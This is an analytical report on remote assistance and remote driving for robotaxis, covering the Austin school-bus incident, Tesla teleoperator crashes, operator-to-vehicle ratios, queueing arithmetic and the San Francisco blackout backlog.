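The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office adds that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

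Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance. That is true of remote driving, but in remote assistance the link causes little of the total delay. If an agent takes five seconds to study the scene and reply, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 69 metres in that time, compared with 2 to 7 metres during the one-way delays in the table. Advice that old is safe only if the car has stopped or checks it against the current scene before acting. Zoox also makes this argument, saying that its robotaxis would not follow guidance based on outdated images if it conflicted with reality.

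Tesla's speed limit makes delay much less dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a delay of half a second in each direction would add about 4.5 metres to the distance the car travels while the driver reacts to a new hazard. At 50 kilometres per hour, it would add about 14 metres. A low speed does not help the driver see an object outside the cameras' view.

### Errors that the vehicle does not notice

Remote assistants wait for requests instead of watching the road, so they avoid the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. But a car may never request help if its software misreads a scene with high confidence.

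Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 may have involved errors that the software did not detect. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company recalled 4,488 robotaxis in November after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and that it was keeping its cars off freeways until it had a final fix. If the software took the closed lanes for open ones, it would not have requested help from a remote assistant, who would probably have recognised the closures easily.

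Some errors also leave the vehicle no time to request help from a remote operator. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

The miss probability for a remote assistant therefore depends on the car as well as the person. Let a be the probability that the car asks in time, given that it is about to make a dangerous error, and c the probability that the answer then prevents the harm. The miss probability is

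q = 1 − a × c

Suppose a is 20% and c is 95%. The assistant then fails to prevent 81% of the dangerous errors. Even a perfect assistant would fail to prevent 80%, because the car requests help with only one error in five. If engineers doubled the share of errors that prompt a request, the original assistant would fail to prevent 62%. Better operator training can therefore achieve little until the software detects more of its own errors. A developer could make the car request help more readily, but this would also produce more unnecessary requests.

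### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in which a remote operator gave the wrong answer to a query from an automated vehicle. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, and Texas law required drivers approaching the bus to stop.

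An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

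Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo requires its remote staff to be licensed. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so an image from a fraction of a second earlier should have shown them too.

The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two questions and "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent may also have seen other cars pass the bus and concluded that it was not loading, or may have misread the image. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what was on the agent's screen, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report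 to take 12 to 24 months.

It was daylight, the weather was clear and the car had already stopped, so the agent didn't need to hurry. Five human drivers with a direct view of the bus also passed it, but some may have seen the signals and ignored them, so this is weak evidence that the signals were hard to see.

Waymo's car had acted correctly before the human became involved. It could have stayed where it was until the bus left, but the human's wrong answer turned a delay into a traffic violation that could have endangered a child. In Strigini and colleagues' conditional model, this error belongs to the term for human failures when the machine works.

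### Why the vehicle accepted the wrong answer

The school-bus incident led Markey's office to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In its letter, sent five weeks after the incident, Waymo stated that its system rejects unsafe path suggestions and that the company tests this in every software release.

The assurances may be accurate for the dangers that the companies describe. Motional mentions an object in the planned path, and Waymo mentions a cyclist about to enter it. The car can detect both with its own sensors, whatever the operator says. In Austin the path was clear, but the lights and stop arms meant it was unsafe to proceed. The car had requested help because it could not interpret them confidently, so it had little basis for rejecting the operator's answer.

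The probability that advice leads to a dangerous manoeuvre is e × (1 − r), where e is the probability that the operator gives dangerous advice and r is the probability that the car rejects it. Suppose operators give dangerous advice once in 1,000 requests. If the car rejects 99% of bad paths, one request in 100,000 leads to a dangerous manoeuvre. If it rejects only 10% of wrong answers about signs and signals, the figure is about one in 1,100. A company that tests its cars only with bad paths would measure only the first value of r.

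Waymo could reduce this risk by asking two agents whenever an answer would let a stopped car pass a possible school bus. It could also have the car wait if the car's software still estimates a substantial chance that the bus's signals are on. Either measure would sometimes hold up traffic behind a parked bus.

Remote assistance does not explain the whole school-bus problem, which also involved a software defect that could make a Waymo car pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a car in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software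 on 17 November 2025, and in December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles over the defect.

The violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes one on 25 March 2026. In November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Cars can illegally pass a bus without being cited, so this does not show that the violations have stopped. NHTSA's inquiry is meant to find the causes, and could show how many of the incidents followed a remote agent's answer.

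### Crashes under Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's crash reports describe collisions that happened while a person was driving the car remotely. The first two accounts in this table come from *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026). The third comes from *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (Electrek, 2026), which also gives the speed in the first crash.

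| | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver did |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | It would not move forward | Turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph |
| Austin, January 2026 | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | Drove straight into a construction barricade at about 9 mph |
| Houston, May 2026 | It had stopped in a dead-end street | Drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph |

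Motorhead counts five such crashes in reports up to September 2026. In four of them the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a crash in which a remote person was driving, as expected, because neither company uses remote driving.

Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but such reports leave out successful interventions. If Tesla's operators had intervened 5,000 times, five crashes would be a rate of one in 1,000, but if they had intervened only 50 times, it would be one in ten. Tesla has not disclosed how many times its operators have intervened.

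The selection effect applies to remote drivers too. They take over in places the software could not handle, such as a dead-end street, so their crash rate should be higher than that of equally skilled ordinary drivers.

Delay alone probably doesn't explain the three crashes in the table. A car travelling at 9 miles per hour covers 1.2 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, and the fence and the barricade were not moving, so a driver who saw them in good time could have stopped. The remote drivers may have misjudged the distance on a screen or had a poor view of the car's front corners, but the accounts are too short to confirm either. In Houston, Tesla described the stump as hidden, so the cameras and the operator may both have lacked a usable view of it. Someone who got out to look might have found it.

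These crashes also weaken Tesla's statement to Markey that all remote actions take place within a "carefully validated safety envelope". The speed limit kept the damage small, but the protections did not keep the vehicles from hitting a fence or a barricade.

### Whether the operator is a safety channel

The companies answer most of these concerns by saying that the operator is not there to prevent crashes. Motional says it does not use remote assistance as a failsafe. Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe if nobody responds to a request, and Waymo says its software handles all collision avoidance. If this is right, a blocked camera or a slow link delays the passenger but does not make the trip more dangerous.

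Markey's office argues that the companies' plans for lost connections concede that their cars depend on remote operators to deal with dangerous or uncertain situations, because the cars pull over when they can't reach one. Motional describes stopping as a precaution. Stopping shows that the company doesn't want its cars to continue for long without help, but the cars could still be able to stop safely by themselves.

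The reply holds when the car recognises that it needs help and can wait somewhere safe, such as the edge of a quiet street. It doesn't hold for a robotaxi stopped on a railway crossing or in a fast lane, where a quick and correct answer could prevent a crash. Waymo evidently considers this possible, since it built its 2-mile-per-hour tool for cars stuck in a lane of a fast road. Tesla says its remote drivers can promptly move a car that is in "a compromising position".

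The reply also assumes that an answer can't make a safe car unsafe. The Austin car was safe while it waited, and it left because of the agent's answer. An operator can therefore add risk even in a system that never needs one to prevent a crash. To exclude that risk, the car would have to verify every answer that could put someone in danger, including answers to questions it could not resolve itself.

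## How many vehicles one remote operator can back up

Even a remote operator who never makes mistakes can't help one car while busy with another. How often cars have to wait depends on how many share an operator, how often they ask for help and how long each answer takes. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 agents on duty for more than 3,000 cars, which works out to about 43 cars per agent.

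### What the ratios count

Waymo's 3,000 cars include those that are parked or charging. According to the letter, the cars together drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If a car in service averages 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 cars are in service at a typical moment, and each agent covers about 23 of them.

The ratio has probably changed since February, when Waymo served six US cities. By August it served 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and its November recall covered 4,488 robotaxis. With 70 agents, each would back up 64 of those cars, but Waymo had said it would adjust staffing as the rate of requests changed.

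Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive said the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. By those figures, each assistant was busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

China's transport ministry issued guidelines in December 2023 that let fully autonomous taxis use remote safety staff if local authorities approve. Global Times reports that the guidelines require at least one person for every three vehicles, and MLex's *Highly automated taxis should have safety person on board, Chinese regulator says* (2023) describes the job as monitoring. Human Progress reports that the requirement has since loosened, and that the Chinese developer Pony.ai had reached 20 vehicles per remote operator by early 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of that year.

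Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can remotely approve manoeuvres or switch the system off. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of cars that have no responsible person on board. Neither law sets how many vehicles one person may oversee.

| | Vehicles per person | The person's main task |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43, including parked cars | Answer requests |
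| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20 | Assist stopped or uncertain cars |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 15 to 20 | Answer requests |
| Chinese guidelines, December 2023 | At most 3 | Monitor |
| Remote driving | 1 | Drive |

The Chinese limit is 14 times stricter than Waymo's ratio, but it applies to people who monitor cars, not to people who answer requests. Even three cars are a lot to monitor, because a person who divides their attention equally between three screens will be looking at the wrong one when two-thirds of sudden errors begin.

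### The arithmetic of a queue

The average number of busy agents is

vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × hours per request

Suppose 70 agents support 3,000 cars, each car makes one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. On average, 50 agents are then busy and 20 are free. If requests arrive independently and at random, a standard formula for call centres (Erlang C) predicts that only about one request in 200 will have to wait, typically for a few seconds.

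If requests triple to 9,000 an hour, the company needs 150 agents. The 70 on duty can answer only 4,200 an hour, so the backlog initially grows by 4,800 an hour. Growth slows as more cars stop, because waiting cars make no new requests. The queue levels off at about 1,600 stopped cars, each waiting more than 20 minutes.

| Requests per vehicle-hour | Agents needed | Initial growth of the backlog with 70 agents | Cars stopped once the queue settles |
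|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | None | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,800 an hour | 900 |
| 3 | 150 | 4,800 an hour | 1,600 |
| 6 | 300 | 13,800 an hour | 2,300 |

These numbers are for a fleet in which every car stops until an agent answers. Waymo's cars normally resolve most of their requests themselves before an agent answers, so an ordinary rise in requests would do less harm than the table suggests.

Slower answers can have the same effect as extra requests. If agents took 90 seconds instead of 60, the original 3,000 requests an hour would require 75 agents, more than Waymo's 70. Specialisation also makes more requests wait. If certification for different types of request split the 70 agents into two groups of 35, each handling half the requests, about one request in 25 would have to wait instead of one in 200.

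### The real request rates are secret

Outsiders cannot replace these assumed numbers with real ones, because all seven companies withheld their intervention rates from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies measure sessions differently. Waymo said that the number of requests was immaterial because its cars resolve most of them on their own, and that requests per mile had fallen over time.

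These are reasons to publish the figures with definitions rather than withhold them. A regulator could ask for separate counts of requests made, requests answered and answers that changed what the car did. Waymo also treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although anyone can calculate it from the two numbers in its letter. At a hearing in San Francisco two weeks after the letter, the company again declined to give the ratio, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

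The published numbers allow a rough upper limit on how often Waymo's agents answer its cars. If agents spend 70% of their time giving answers that take a minute each, they give about 2,900 answers an hour, or one for every 8 miles the fleet drives. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they give one every 4 miles. The true rate could be far lower, since agents may spend much of their time waiting. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars started a remote session every 4 to 5 miles.

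Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's agents typically work nine-hour shifts and can log out whenever they are tired, and the system then gives their work to others. This works well on a quiet day, but during a surge each agent who logs out leaves the others with a longer queue. A company can't quickly double the number of people on duty, because keeping even 70 on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 employees working 40 hours a week.

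### Experiments on supervising several vehicles

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the "fan-out". If a machine can run for a time N without attention and then needs a person for a time I, the fan-out is at most N/I + 1. If each car drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can handle at most 60 cars. The operator also needs time to switch from one scene to the next. If that takes 15 seconds per request, the limit falls to 48.

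In an experiment published in 2007, Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which flew by themselves but sometimes needed redirecting to a new target. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

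The number of missiles is a poor guide to how many robotaxis one agent can back up, because the participants followed the same missiles throughout, while a remote agent gets a different car with almost every request. The 70% limit is more likely to apply to robotaxis. In the queueing example, agents are busy 71% of the time on an ordinary day, so the company would have little room for a surge even before any car had to wait.

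Time pressure can also make answers worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents give one dangerous answer in 1,000 at a normal pace and one in 200 when they hurry. In a normal hour, they answer 3,000 requests and give three dangerous answers. During a surge, they hurry through 4,200 requests and give 21. A company that reports only how quickly it cleared the backlog would leave out this increase. Waymo measures both how correct its agents' answers are and how long they take.

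### The San Francisco blackout

If cars asked for help independently, a fleet that averages 3,000 requests an hour would rarely make fewer than about 2,890 or more than about 3,110. The total can be far higher in a common-cause failure, when a power cut, network outage, storm or software fault affects many cars at once.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

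Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume, and cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions. Waymo doesn't explain the timing, but the sun had just set, which may have made unlit signals harder for the software to recognise.

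Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. In all, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars by hand. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. It also states that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion also caused some of the stops.

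*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that city agencies identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight during the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The city can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and it expects that many incidents went unrecorded because its staff were busy.

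Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and the agents' responses to cars. The hotline was the backup for cars that the agents couldn't get moving, so the same event overloaded both the agents and the hotline. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending the service did not move the cars that were already stuck.

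Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, which means more agents would have helped only the cars that could still connect to them. In its filing, Waymo attributes the long waits to the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections, so the queue was probably the larger problem.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The company kept its cars in service while the queue grew, which fits that description. But the software also helped create the queue, because its designers had made the cars request confirmation at signals they could usually handle.

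Stanford CIS observes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that remote assistants may struggle to clear such a jam if the system treats each car as independent. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer.

Trouble in a small part of a fleet can be enough to overload the remote agents. Suppose that 500 of 3,000 cars are in a blackout and each requests help six times an hour, while the others still request it once an hour. The fleet then makes 5,500 requests an hour, which is 1,300 more than 70 agents can answer if each request takes a minute. If all cities share the same agents, a power cut in San Francisco may delay help for a car in Phoenix.

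### Reducing the surge

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. This is much cheaper than keeping hundreds of spare agents, but it removes a human check from some crossings. The 7,000 crossings on the day of the blackout are some evidence that the cars can handle dark signals without that check, though agents had confirmed an undisclosed number of them.

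The change also applies only to dark signals. An earthquake would create other problems, such as rubble, closed bridges or crowds in the road. Zoox has a more general remedy. It monitors how busy its operators are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Taking cars out of service early limits how many can get stuck, whatever the cause.

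San Francisco's agencies want the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to have companies test those plans with the city. In an earlier, smaller incident on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings argues that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

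A fixed ratio of cars to operators would be a crude rule. A limit of three cars per operator would require 1,000 operators for a fleet of 3,000 cars, far more than it needs on most days, and they still couldn't help if the network failed. A regulator could instead set a maximum waiting time and require the company to show, in a drill or a simulation, that it can stay within that limit when several hundred cars request help at once.

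### Fleet-wide stops in 2026

The largest similar event of 2026 happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March. More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at once, some on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt (DZRH News, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions.

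City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes one passenger stranded on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. He filmed the car's help line repeatedly disconnecting his calls, and eventually reached customer service by telephone. In San Francisco a surge in requests kept cars waiting, but in Wuhan a fault stopped the cars before passengers called for help. Extra operators could have reassured the Wuhan passengers sooner, but might not have been able to restart the cars.

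A Pony.ai operator described a similar situation in KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. After emergency systems pulled several cars over, she spent several hours checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. One stopped car can therefore occupy an operator for far longer than the minute assumed in the queueing example.

*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again over the Fourth of July holiday, this time because they had run out of charge. A remote operator cannot move a car with a flat battery, so a company also needs enough people on the street to retrieve such cars. The ratio of operators to vehicles does not count these people.

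### Too few requests

As software improves, operators may have too little to do. In a 2013 study by Cummings and colleagues, people supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, but they apparently checked back often enough to catch what mattered.

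A remote agent can't check back in the same way, because there is no car to follow between requests. When a request arrives, the agent has to understand a scene without having seen how it developed. A driver who has just watched a lorry pull over and switch on its hazard lights knows that it is parked. An agent who first sees the lorry when the car is already waiting behind it may think it is stopped in traffic. Replaying the last ten seconds would help, but would delay the answer by ten seconds.

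A company can keep its agents busy by employing fewer of them. In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*, Peng says that the ratio of staff to vehicles will not rise significantly even if the fleet grows rapidly. But cutting staff to match everyday requests makes a surge more dangerous. Suppose that better software reduces requests to one per car every ten hours, and the company cuts its 70 agents to seven. On a normal day they are as busy as before, but if 500 cars in a blackout still send six requests an hour each, those cars alone need 50 agents.

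The company could avoid this by keeping more agents than it needs on a normal day and having them practise between requests. Waymo already trains its agents on playbacks of real events, and they could rehearse a surge in requests using a recording of a blackout.
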